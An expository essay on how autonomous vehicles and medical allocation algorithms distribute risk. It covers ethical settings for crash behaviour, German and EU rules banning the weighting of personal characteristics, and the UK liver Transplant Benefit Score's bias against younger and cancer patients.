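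The ratio $x/(1-x)$ is the weight the passenger gives his own life relative to a stranger's. When $x$ is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, which many people might forgive. When $x$ is 0.95, it is 19, so the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty rather than expose its passenger to a risk of death above 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They want each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be, and would hold the manufacturer liable along with the passenger if the knob allowed an illegal choice. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. Higher premiums would discourage some owners, but would bring back the usual complaint about markets, that the rich could easily afford to pay.

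Even the impartial position depends on a disputed theory. Suppose staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60 percent chance of killing each of three bystanders. A car that minimises expected deaths would stay on course, since 0.9 is less than 1.8, but one that minimises the largest risk to any individual would swerve. Contissa and colleagues prefer the first answer, because somebody equally likely to be any of the four people would face a risk of 22.5 percent if the car stayed on course and 45 percent if it swerved. This argument is reasonable, but a passenger does not make it by turning the knob to "impartial".

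The knob protects the owner's freedom of conscience at the expense of other people's safety. A patient who buys a kidney spends his own money, whereas an owner who chooses the egoistic setting endangers pedestrians, who have no knob of their own. Some limits on the owner's choice would help protect them. CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), an opinion from France's national committee on digital ethics, recommends that private cars in automated mode offer only preset, standardised and certified types of driving. The committee discussed unavoidable crashes but made no recommendation about them. If the certified options did include ethics settings, whoever certified them would decide how much danger an owner could shift onto other people.

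### The prisoner's dilemma of settings

Free choice may also be bad for the owners. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that it would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all act selfishly than if none did. The following invented figures are one driver's risk of death, in deaths per 100,000 drivers a year.

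| | All other cars impartial | All other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Her car impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Her car selfish | 1 | 3 |

If the other cars are all impartial, a driver can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If they are all selfish, she can cut it from 4 to 3. If a share $s$ of them is selfish and the risk rises evenly with $s$, an impartial car gives her a risk of $2+2s$ and a selfish one $1+2s$, so the selfish setting always lowers her risk by 1. Every other driver can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, each faces a risk of 3 instead of the 2 they would face if all chose the impartial setting.

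Trust does not solve the problem, because a driver who is certain that everyone else has chosen the impartial setting still gains by switching to a selfish one. Drivers also cannot easily punish selfishness, because they cannot see how other cars are set. Gogoll and Müller conclude that one setting, which minimises harm, should be mandatory for everyone. They think this is in each driver's considered interest, even though her car might sacrifice her.

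Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises a numerical example from their paper in which three people travel in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 under the mandatory setting and 1.5 under selfish ones. The second figure is the average of one death and two, as expected if the two cars are equally likely to lose. Somebody equally likely to be any of the three people therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the mandatory setting and 1 in 2 under selfish ones.

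The "equally likely" assumption is questionable. A parent who usually drives with three children gains a lot from a rule that favors the larger number of people, while a commuter who always drives alone gains less and may lose. If the commuter's own risk were 3.5 under the mandatory rule and 3 when all cars were selfish, she would have no selfish reason to accept the mandate. Pedestrians without cars have good reason to want it, but they aren't players in this game because they have no setting to choose. Including them strengthens the case for a mandatory rule on grounds of fairness, but the argument then no longer rests on each driver's own interest.

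The temptation to choose a selfish setting may also be small. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner protected its own occupants only slightly better than one that combined several principles. An owner who knew this might not bother to change the setting. But she would lose nothing by changing it, and a carmaker could advertise even a tiny advantage as putting her family first.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* presents a trilemma between personal settings, a mandatory setting and no setting, and defends the last as the only plausible solution. But a car with no personal or mandatory setting still has to choose a speed and a position in its lane, and those choices divide risk among road users. Engineers would still decide how the car makes them, but their decisions would be harder to find.

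### What people approve of and what they would buy

The prisoner's dilemma is an argument about incentives, so it matters whether real people would behave as it predicts. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* between June and November 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each participant 25 cents.

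| Study | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it saved only one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative on board, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths |
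| 4 | 267 | Given 100 points to divide among algorithms, people gave the one that kills its passenger to save ten a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars and 33 as a choice for their own |
| 5 | 376 | The median rating for the morality of self-sacrifice was 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing it by law stayed below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without a government rule requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one |

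In the third study, people who imagined a relative in the car still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale, but they didn't want to buy a car programmed to make that sacrifice. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have impartial cars while they ride in protective ones.

The last two studies raise a problem for Gogoll and Müller's remedy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory impartial setting could lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from using driverless cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, driverless cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and impartial ones would kill 90. If a mandatory rule delays the switch by a year, 900 more people die that year. The rule then prevents 10 deaths a year, so it takes 90 years to offset the deaths caused by the delay.

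That calculation assumes the delay is real, and the surveys are weak evidence that it is. They asked about a product nobody could buy, just after asking people to picture their own car killing them. A buyer in a showroom is more likely to look at the price and the crash rating. The scenarios also described a single crash rather than a driver's overall risk, so participants had no reason to think that a rule binding everyone might make them safer. Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on this reduction in risk, from 3 to 2 in the invented figures above, but nobody seems to have told the participants about it. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last.

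### Leaving it to chance

A lottery would spare owners, engineers and legislators from ranking the possible victims. In *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* (2017), the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues that choosing at random is the only ethically acceptable answer when a machine faces two morally unacceptable options.

Grinbaum begins by explaining that a learning system finds statistical patterns in data and applies them to individuals, although a pattern about a group may reveal nothing about a particular member. He compares this to the informers of imperial Rome. In one ancient story, a man who has recently inherited a fortune is in prison because rich men in general might use their money to fund a plot. The system also learns the words "good" and "evil" only from the sentences in which people use them. Grinbaum thinks engineers cannot give the system a ranking of values when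 people refuse to rank those values themselves. He considers drawing lots the only procedure that is neither good nor bad, so it keeps the machine out of human moral judgement.

Grinbaum's model is a story from the Book of Joshua, as the Talmud expands it. The Israelites lose a battle because one of them has taken forbidden goods. Joshua asks God who did it, and God refuses to be an informer and tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on anyone. Joshua replies that the tribes will also divide the promised land by lot, and Achan confesses. Grinbaum thinks Achan confessed because he understood that trust in the procedure was at stake, not his own life.

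The lot that picked out Achan is an odd model for a crash. Achan's confession confirmed that the lot had found the guilty man, but a pedestrian whom the car hits at random has done nothing wrong, and no later discovery will show that the draw was correct. Chance also removes less human judgement than Grinbaum suggests. It takes the final choice away from the machine, but engineers still have to decide which crashes call for a draw and who is in it. Hospital administrators make the same kind of decisions when they allocate kidneys by lot.

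In Orange's interview *Randomness*, Grinbaum explains that chance doesn't undo the harm, and that a computer's pseudo-random numbers can replace true randomness provided that users believe the choice is random. A carmaker could exploit that belief by announcing a fair draw between passengers and pedestrians while its software picked the pedestrian 60 percent of the time. An outsider would need to see about 200 such crashes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias, which could take many years. An inspector with access to the code could check for bias by running it thousands of times in an afternoon.

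In a later talk, Grinbaum (2020) defends opacity as an essential value in machine ethics. The kind of opacity he wants could survive inspection. Regulators could check the procedure while each result stayed unpredictable, just as everybody can know that a coin is fair without knowing how it will land. Public trust may be harder to get. Grinbaum admits in the interview that people tend to find random draws unacceptable and even unfair, and mentions the French systems for allocating university places.

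The most obvious objection to an even draw is that it ignores how many people would die. If a car must kill either one person or five, a coin toss leads to three deaths on average, while always saving the larger group leads to one. A coin toss also ignores fault. It would give a cyclist riding lawfully in her lane the same chance of being spared as a driver who has just run a red light into the car's path.

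A weighted lottery is one reply. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the strongest claim always wins, a slightly weaker one counts for nothing. A lottery can give each claim a chance that matches its strength. In the crash with one person and five, the car could save the group with probability 5/6 and the single person with probability 1/6. The expected number of deaths would be

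$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 5 \approx 1.67.$$

That is much better than the three under a coin toss, though still worse than one. The lottery could account for fault in the same way. If running a red light halved the strength of the driver's claim, he would have a 1 in 3 chance of being spared and the cyclist would have a 2 in 3 chance.

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would still prefer the rule of saving the greater number, which gives her a 1 in 6 chance of dying, compared with about 28 percent under the weighted lottery. But road users don't all face the same odds. Cyclists mostly ride alone and cars often carry several people, so the rule would tend to go against cyclists in crash after crash. A weighted lottery would at least save some of them. It is hard to say whether that is worth two extra deaths in every three such crashes, but most people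 would probably say no.

Weighting the lottery also requires somebody to decide how much running a red light weakens a claim to be saved, which is the kind of numerical ranking Grinbaum wanted to avoid and thinks people can't make. So a weighted lottery can be defended on Broome's grounds, but hardly on Grinbaum's.

Random choice makes most sense when the reasons on each side are equal, as when one person stands on each side of the car. Engineers need some rule for ties, but a fixed one such as "go right" could do systematic harm. In countries that drive on the right, it would send every car in the fleet towards the cyclists and pedestrians at the edge of the road. Choosing at random spreads that risk. However, a planner like the one from Munich makes a new plan every tenth of a second. If it picked a side at random each time, the car might swing left, then right, and hit both people. It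 would have to pick once and keep to that side unless the danger changed.

### Asking the public

The third source is public opinion. Researchers at MIT built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and asked which they preferred. The scenes varied in how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing lawfully, and whether they were inside the car. Some of the potential victims were pets. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, reports that the experiment collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

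Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries with similar answers formed three clusters, which were Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which public to follow, and whether a car should change its rule when it crosses a border.

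The large sample makes the results seem more reliable than they are. Visitors chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young men. If 40 million independent people had answered one question, the margin of error would be less than 0.02 percentage points. But suppose that 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women favour some option, and that 70 percent of the visitors are men. The survey would show 57 percent support when the true figure was 55 percent. That error is more than a hundred times the margin, and adding more visitors of the same kind would not reduce it. The format also limited the answers, because a visitor who thought that age should make no difference had no way to say so and still had to pick somebody.

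Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues treated visitors as voters to turn their answers into a rule that a car can follow. They estimated from each voter's answers how much weight that voter gave to features such as age or lawful crossing, then averaged the weights of all the voters into one model. When a new dilemma arises, the car applies that model to estimate which outcome the voters would collectively prefer, without holding a new vote.

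Averaging voters' preferences can produce a decision that most of them oppose. In a simplified version with three voters, each gives one point to every life saved. Ann gives no extra points to somebody who is crossing lawfully, Ben gives half a point, and Carl gives three. The car must hit either two jaywalkers or one lawful pedestrian. Sparing the jaywalkers is worth 2 points to everyone. Sparing the lawful pedestrian is worth 1 point to Ann, 1.5 to Ben and 4 to Carl. In a vote, Ann and Ben would spare the jaywalkers and win by two to one. But the average bonus for lawful crossing is about 1.17 points, so sparing the lawful pedestrian is worth 2.17 points in the averaged model, and the car spares her because Carl's preference is so much stronger than the others'. Some people would defend that result, but it isn't majority rule, and a voter is unlikely to guess from the survey that her answers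 will count in this way.

The British philosopher John Harris objects to basing crash rules on public opinion. He argues that a preference for killing one person to save another does not license anybody to do it, however many people share that preference. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status, so if popularity could justify a crash rule, it could justify hitting a homeless person to spare an executive. The Seattle committee considered income and education when it allocated dialysis, and its decisions would have been no fairer if the public had voted for the same criteria.

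Awad and colleagues defend the experiment on more modest grounds. They argue that experts may agree on a rule and still fail if the public finds it intolerable, so policymakers should know in advance what people will object to, even though surveys should not dictate the rule. In *Voiture autonome*, Bonnefon (2017) presented the project to French newspaper readers in this spirit, asking what would shock them and what risks they would accept for themselves, other passengers and passers-by.

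This is a good defence of the survey, but accepting it means giving up the idea that opinion can be the source of the rule. Dumouchel describes the experiment as an attempt to reach conclusions about which moral rules cars should have, so not everyone reads it modestly. Noothigattu's system is harder to defend on modest grounds, since it uses the averaged answers to make the choice. Engineers could restrict it by removing features such as status and sex before fitting the model, but somebody would have to decide which features to remove, for reasons that could not come from the survey.

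### Opinion that nobody states

Public opinion can also shape a crash rule without a survey, much as custom shaped the rule in the town with ten places, where doctors gradually stopped treating patients over 65. In The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*, the bioethicist Daniel Callahan predicts something similar for cars. He doubts that philosophers can supply the exact moral algorithm that others have called for. He expects society to muddle through, with buyers refusing dangerous cars, manufacturers trying to satisfy them, insurers setting premiums and regulators looking for defects. He thinks the result would be messy, but that people could reach sensible agreements democratically if companies disclosed their failures promptly.

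The Moral Machine makes public an attitude like the doctors'. Once researchers publish a figure for the preference for the young, older people can see how others rank them. This is offensive, but it also lets them object before anyone programs the preference into a car. Calabresi and Bobbitt explain why a society might prefer to leave such things unsaid. For road users the case for openness seems stronger, because one company's software can apply the same preference in every car it sells.

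A driverless car always has an algorithm, whereas Callahan expected to do without them. If nobody chooses the rule openly, a car trained on recordings of human drivers will copy their habits, including how close they pass cyclists, and cyclists will have had no chance to object.

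## What laws and regulators forbid a vehicle to weigh

Legislators in Germany and the European Union have forbidden driverless cars to weigh people by personal characteristics such as age when the car can't avoid putting somebody's life at risk. Part of the reasoning behind this ban comes from a German court case about hijacked aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once they had met his demands.

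After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people who often flew challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck it down.

One ground was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons against a disaster. The other was human dignity, which the court held forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object". Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot save themselves. A state that shoots them down decides on its own whether they will live and, in the court's words, uses their deaths "as a means to save others".

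The court also rejected several arguments for the power. It called the idea that passengers consent to the risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains. Officials could also rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association testified that interceptor crews can see very little of what is happening on board, so the order to fire might come too early. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only means the constitution allows.

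The dignity objection does not apply if only the attackers are on board, because they created the danger and can end it by giving up. Wreckage could still kill people below, and the court left the minister to consider that risk in each case. The court therefore forbade a law that authorised deliberately killing innocent people, but it did not forbid every state action that puts them in danger.

The phrase "as a means" is not quite exact, because the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. Shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if it had no passengers. The court's stronger point is that no legislature may declare in advance that it is permissible to kill certain innocent people. It did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. Software differs from a person who acts and then faces a court, because its instructions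 must be written in advance.

### What the Ethics Commission decided

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which later compared crash programming to compulsory vaccination. A former judge of the Constitutional Court chaired it, and its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published twenty rules in 2017.

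One rule requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that even this rule could lead to bad outcomes, since property damage might include an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a large city. It adopted the rule because engineers could implement it and it offered the greatest reduction in harm in most cases.

The commission treated choices between one life and another differently, holding that they depend too much on the situation to be standardised, or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find her not culpable. This resembles Tessman's view that someone can do wrong without deserving blame. The commission doubted that engineers could turn such verdicts into a program, because courts reach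 them after the event and take special circumstances into account.

The commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a program makes that choice, the driver no longer decides whether to accept his own death, and the commission thought this threatened his moral self-determination even if the program chose correctly. This worry is reasonable from the driver's point of view, but his self-determination can't be all that matters, because the children have no say in either case.

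In another rule, the commission prohibited any distinction by "age, gender, physical or mental constitution", a ban that later became law. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge says that a car faced with hitting either a child or an older person should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

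Under the same rule, victims may not be offset against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciles the two statements by limiting its vaccination argument to the time before anyone knows who will be in the crash. Once particular people are in danger, nobody may sacrifice one of them to save several others.

It attached the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose a crash rule lowers a passenger's yearly risk of death from 15 to 8 in a million and a cyclist's from 5 to 4. Both are safer, but the passenger's risk falls by more, so the rule fails if we take the condition literally, as would nearly any real program. A more workable reading is that nobody's risk may rise. That still excludes the crash rule described earlier that doubled the danger to cyclists.

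The commission could not agree on how a car should choose between people who are all already in danger. If a car is sliding towards five people on a crossing and will hit three if it steers left and two if it steers right, steering right seems obviously better. The commission thought it reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people. But the same principle might justify shooting down the hijacked plane, since its passengers and the people on the ground are all in danger too. The members asked for further study.

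The commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life for others, so the car need not put its passengers last. It also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In the hillside case, the first principle lets the car stay on the road, but the second seems to protect the children. The two principles are compatible only if a car that brakes in its lane and still hits the children has not "sacrificed" them.

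### What became law

In 2021, Germany made it a technical requirement that some self-driving cars not weigh lives by personal characteristics. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government's bill to amend the road traffic act, covered cars that drive themselves within approved areas. It required each car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage, with human life as the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

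The bill dropped the commission's statements about offsetting victims against one another and about people who are not involved in traffic. It did not give these decisions to a human either. Every car covered by the bill has a remote supervisor who can propose a manoeuvre, but if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must not perform it and must move to a safe state.

The EU followed in 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for predefined areas, fixed routes and automated parking. Its wording on personal characteristics is close to Germany's. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".

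Unlike the German bill, the next clause deals with occupants. Under it, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside. This appears to rule out the egoistic setting of the ethical knob. In Contissa and colleagues' continuous version of the knob, an owner could not lawfully give his own life a weight above 0.5, which would rule out their example of 0.6. The clause does not, however, stop a carmaker from putting passengers last.

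Under a third clause, the car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. Giving a cyclist more room because she has no metal shell around her clearly fits this clause. Protecting a child more because she weighs less is harder to classify. With the Munich formula, a collision at 36 km/h changes the speed of a 20 kg child by about 1 km/h more than that of a 75 kg adult. A planner that used real body weights would therefore rate the child's injuries as slightly worse and protect her slightly more. That could count as respecting her vulnerability or as weighting her physical constitution.

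| | Personal characteristics | Number of victims | Occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving | Forbidden | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No duty to sacrifice themselves, but they may not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| Bundesregierung | Forbidden | Not mentioned, beyond a general aim of reducing damage | Not mentioned |
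| European Commission | Forbidden | Not mentioned, beyond a general aim of minimising risk | May not come before people outside |

The EU also defines unreasonable risk in aggregate, by comparing the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users with the level in a manually driven vehicle. A fleet that made passengers much safer and cyclists somewhat less safe could pass, although an approval authority might object on other grounds.

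British, UN and American rules have focused on how safe a car must be. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is little help in a dilemma, since two such drivers might swerve in different directions. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which gives no guidance when every option hurts somebody.

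In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Some states also require permits, but a jury in a lawsuit over a death may be the first outsider to examine how a car divides risk. That leaves much of the question to what Calabresi and Bobbitt call an aresponsible agency. The drawback is that the jury considers only one crash, while the software has been making the same trade-off in every car of its type.

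### How to test for a forbidden weight

To get an operating permit in Germany, a carmaker must show that the vehicle has the required equipment and make a binding declaration that it meets the legal conditions. An inspector can check the declaration for a planner like the one from Munich by reading its cost function. If age and sex don't appear in the function, the planner gives them no direct weight.

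A driving network trained on camera images has no such function to read. The images show whether a person is small, stooped or in a wheelchair, and the network may respond to any of this if the drivers it learned from did. The German and EU rules both forbid a system to "provide for" a weighting. A carmaker could argue that it provided for none, because the network learned the weighting without being instructed to. If regulators accepted that argument, the ban would cover only the systems easiest to inspect.

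They could test the results instead. In simulation, a tester puts a child to the left of the car's path and an adult to the right, makes a collision with one of them unavoidable, and then swaps the two. A car that ignores age should hit each about equally often. About 780 varied scenes would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a car that spares the child in 55 percent of them.

Suppose the tester finds such a difference. The network may give the child's life more weight, or it may steer away because it predicts that children will move suddenly. A car should surely make such predictions, which don't imply that the child matters more. In a planner with separate parts, an inspector can allow age in the part that predicts movement and forbid it in the part that scores harm. A single network has no such boundary, so lawmakers then have to decide whether to forbid the use of a characteristic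 or a difference in who gets hurt.

Both answers have drawbacks. A ban on differences would treat some sensible predictions as violations, and someone would have to set the tolerance, for example at 52 or 55 percent. Developers could comply by penalising the network in training whenever swapping the child and the adult changed its choice. But that training might also make the network less likely to slow down for small figures near schools, as drivers rightly do. The legal ban applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable, and a program that chooses a new path ten times a second never clearly marks when that happens.

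A vehicle can also put some people at a disadvantage before any weighing takes place. If a camera system recognises a child 0.3 seconds later than an adult, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers an extra four metres before it reacts to her. Nobody programmed the car to value her life less, so it may comply with the ban and still be more dangerous to children. Detection requirements would protect her better than the ban does.

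Compliance with the clause on occupants is hard to test because the difference between a selfish planner and an ethical one shows only over many scenes. An authority that relied on a few test drives could approve a car that broke the rule.

Real crashes will provide little evidence. The EU regulation requires a car to record when an emergency manoeuvre began, where it happened and which software version was running. The German bill listed speed, acceleration and position, among other things. Neither list includes camera images, so investigators could establish that a car swerved but couldn't replay the scene to find out whether it would have swerved for somebody older.

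An amendment by the European Commission (2026) may help with responsibility, though not with evidence. It requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with the organisations that help develop the driving system, including suppliers where relevant, so that the safety management system meets the requirements. A carmaker that buys its recognition network from a supplier should therefore find it harder to disclaim responsibility for the supplier's training data.

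### Whether a ban avoids the tragic choice

On one view, these laws let a society escape the tragic choice. A ban on weighing people removes certain reasons from the decision without selecting anybody, much as a hospital might forbid its doctors to consider race, and the society can still claim that all lives are equal. The Constitutional Court did something similar when it refused to let the state choose between the passengers and the people on the ground. If the hijackers then killed people, the hijackers would be responsible for the deaths.

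The other view is that forbidding a vehicle to weigh lives also leads to deaths. Suppose that in 100 crashes a car is heading for two people in its lane and could steer towards one bystander instead. If it always stays in its lane, 200 people die, and if it always swerves, 100 do. A rule against offsetting victims results in 100 more deaths, and everyone who dies under it was in the lane. It may still be the right rule, since the bystanders were safe until the car turned towards them. But a legislature that adopts it has made a second-order determination, meaning a decision about who bears the harm.

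The comparison with the aircraft also weakens here. If a state passes no law on shooting down planes, its air force has no authority to fire, whereas a moving car has no equivalent of doing nothing. Braking in a straight line comes closest, but engineers have to choose and program that response, knowing whom it will tend to hit.

The ban on personal characteristics holds up fairly well against this criticism, even though a car that ignores age will sometimes kill a child when it could have killed somebody with a year to live. The German commission named the characteristics in public and based the ban on equal dignity, so people who think years of life should count know the rule and can argue against it.

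The lack of a rule on numbers is much harder to defend. Neither the German bill nor the EU regulation specifies whether a car may steer towards one person to save two, though both require the car to reduce harm in general. Carmakers can disagree about whether that requirement permits counting lives, and two companies whose cars follow opposite rules could both get approval. Engineers then make the choice the legislature left open, and the victims have no public rule to challenge.

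A legislature could settle more of this without ranking anyone. It could let a car minimise the number of victims among people already in its path, and forbid it to steer at anyone who was not in danger. The German commission failed to reach a consensus on the first rule, so a majority might be hard to find. A failed vote would at least show the public that the question was still open.

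## Allocating organs, ventilators and emergency care by algorithm

German law forbids driverless cars from weighing people by age when lives are at risk, but in the UK, the computer score that ranks most patients for donated livers has included their age since 2018. About 700 people were waiting for a liver when the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported on the system, and 69 had died while waiting in the previous year.

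### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, each liver went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which offered it to patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). A working group looked for a national rule that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined the list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, meaning how much longer each would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant.

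The Transplant Benefit Score estimates this from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, kidney function and several blood results. Four of them, such as the number and size of tumours, apply only to people with liver cancer. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. Counts vary between sources, and *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives 21 for the patient and seven for the donor.

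One statistical model estimates the patient's survival on the waiting list, and another estimates survival after the transplant. Each starts from a reference survival curve $S_0(t)$, the chance that a typical patient is still alive at time $t$, and adjusts it to the individual:

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{k}.$$

The number $k$ is larger for patients whose characteristics make death more likely. If the typical patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving a year, a patient with $k = 2$ has a chance of $0.8^2$, or 64 percent. The score is the area between the patient's two curves over the next five years:

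$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5} \left[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\right] dt.$$

A patient expected to live 4.4 of the next five years with the liver and 0.7 without it scores 3.7 years, or about 1,350 days.

The score is used only after the organ has been offered to patients in immediate danger and some other groups, including certain children. The computer then picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90 percent chance of picking the main list, which it ranks by benefit score within blood-group rules, leaving out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. The other list, which has a 10 percent chance, contains patients with unusual conditions, such as unbearable itching, and is ranked by waiting time. If two patients on the main list have the same score to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number goes first.

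### The effect of a five-year limit

Anyone told that the system maximises years of life would expect it to favour the young. It tends to do the opposite. Researchers ran the score on the records of about 1,800 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, whose liver disease was equally severe in both age groups. These are the median predictions, in days:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
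| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival, and both groups come close to that maximum once they have a new liver. If the younger patient would live another 30 years after the operation and the older one another 12, the real gain would be roughly 27 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older one. But the score ignores any survival beyond five years and ranks the older patient first.

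In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that a patient group warned officials about this in 2015, three years before the system began. The designers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues add that if predicted survival with a transplant is about the same for nearly everyone, subtracting predicted survival without one mostly ranks people by how soon they will die, so the score largely measures need, despite its name.

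There is a reasonable case for treating the sicker patient first. Someone likely to die within nine months can't wait for the next liver, while someone with two years left probably can, so this order may save both. After the change, death rates on the list became more equal across age groups. But the younger patient still has to get a liver in time, and each new arrival with a shorter life expectancy can push her back again. The BBC reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that such decisions were difficult and that the system was saving lives.

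The score also doesn't account for what waiting is like. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) quotes a patient who waited over three years: "I wasn't living; I was existing." PSC is a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties, so a long wait can mean losing a career or the chance to start a family.

Narayanan and colleagues recount a Financial Times investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident. Officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support the weaker claim that many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score as high as older patients who were not yet sick enough to join the list.

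### Cancer and the two sets of models

A second fault affected people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticised the score's results and called for more transparency. According to Narayanan and colleagues, changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" and nothing else could raise their predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered their benefit score. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the system in its first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic.

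The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Perhaps the cancer patients in the data were healthier in other ways, so each model could look reasonable by itself even though comparing the two made no sense. Defenders of the score reply that people with cancer often have more stable livers. That may explain why the average cancer patient ranks lower, but not why the same person should seem safer after developing a tumour.

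To run the test that exposed the fault, a researcher only has to change one entry in a patient's record and recalculate the score. This is much easier than the similar test for cars, in which a tester swaps a child and an adult. A surgeon and his team built a web page for testing the score this way, and Meredith used it to see how her age affected her result.

### What officials have changed

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records an October 2022 update to the models' estimates. Narayanan and colleagues describe this update as a correction of the cancer problem. In May 2023 officials also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In April 2025 PSC Support and other charities were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

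The results since 2018 are less impressive than either side's account might suggest. In the years before the change, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the yearly figure ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Survival a year after surgery did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of these years, and livers also began to be shared nationwide in 2018, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the score.

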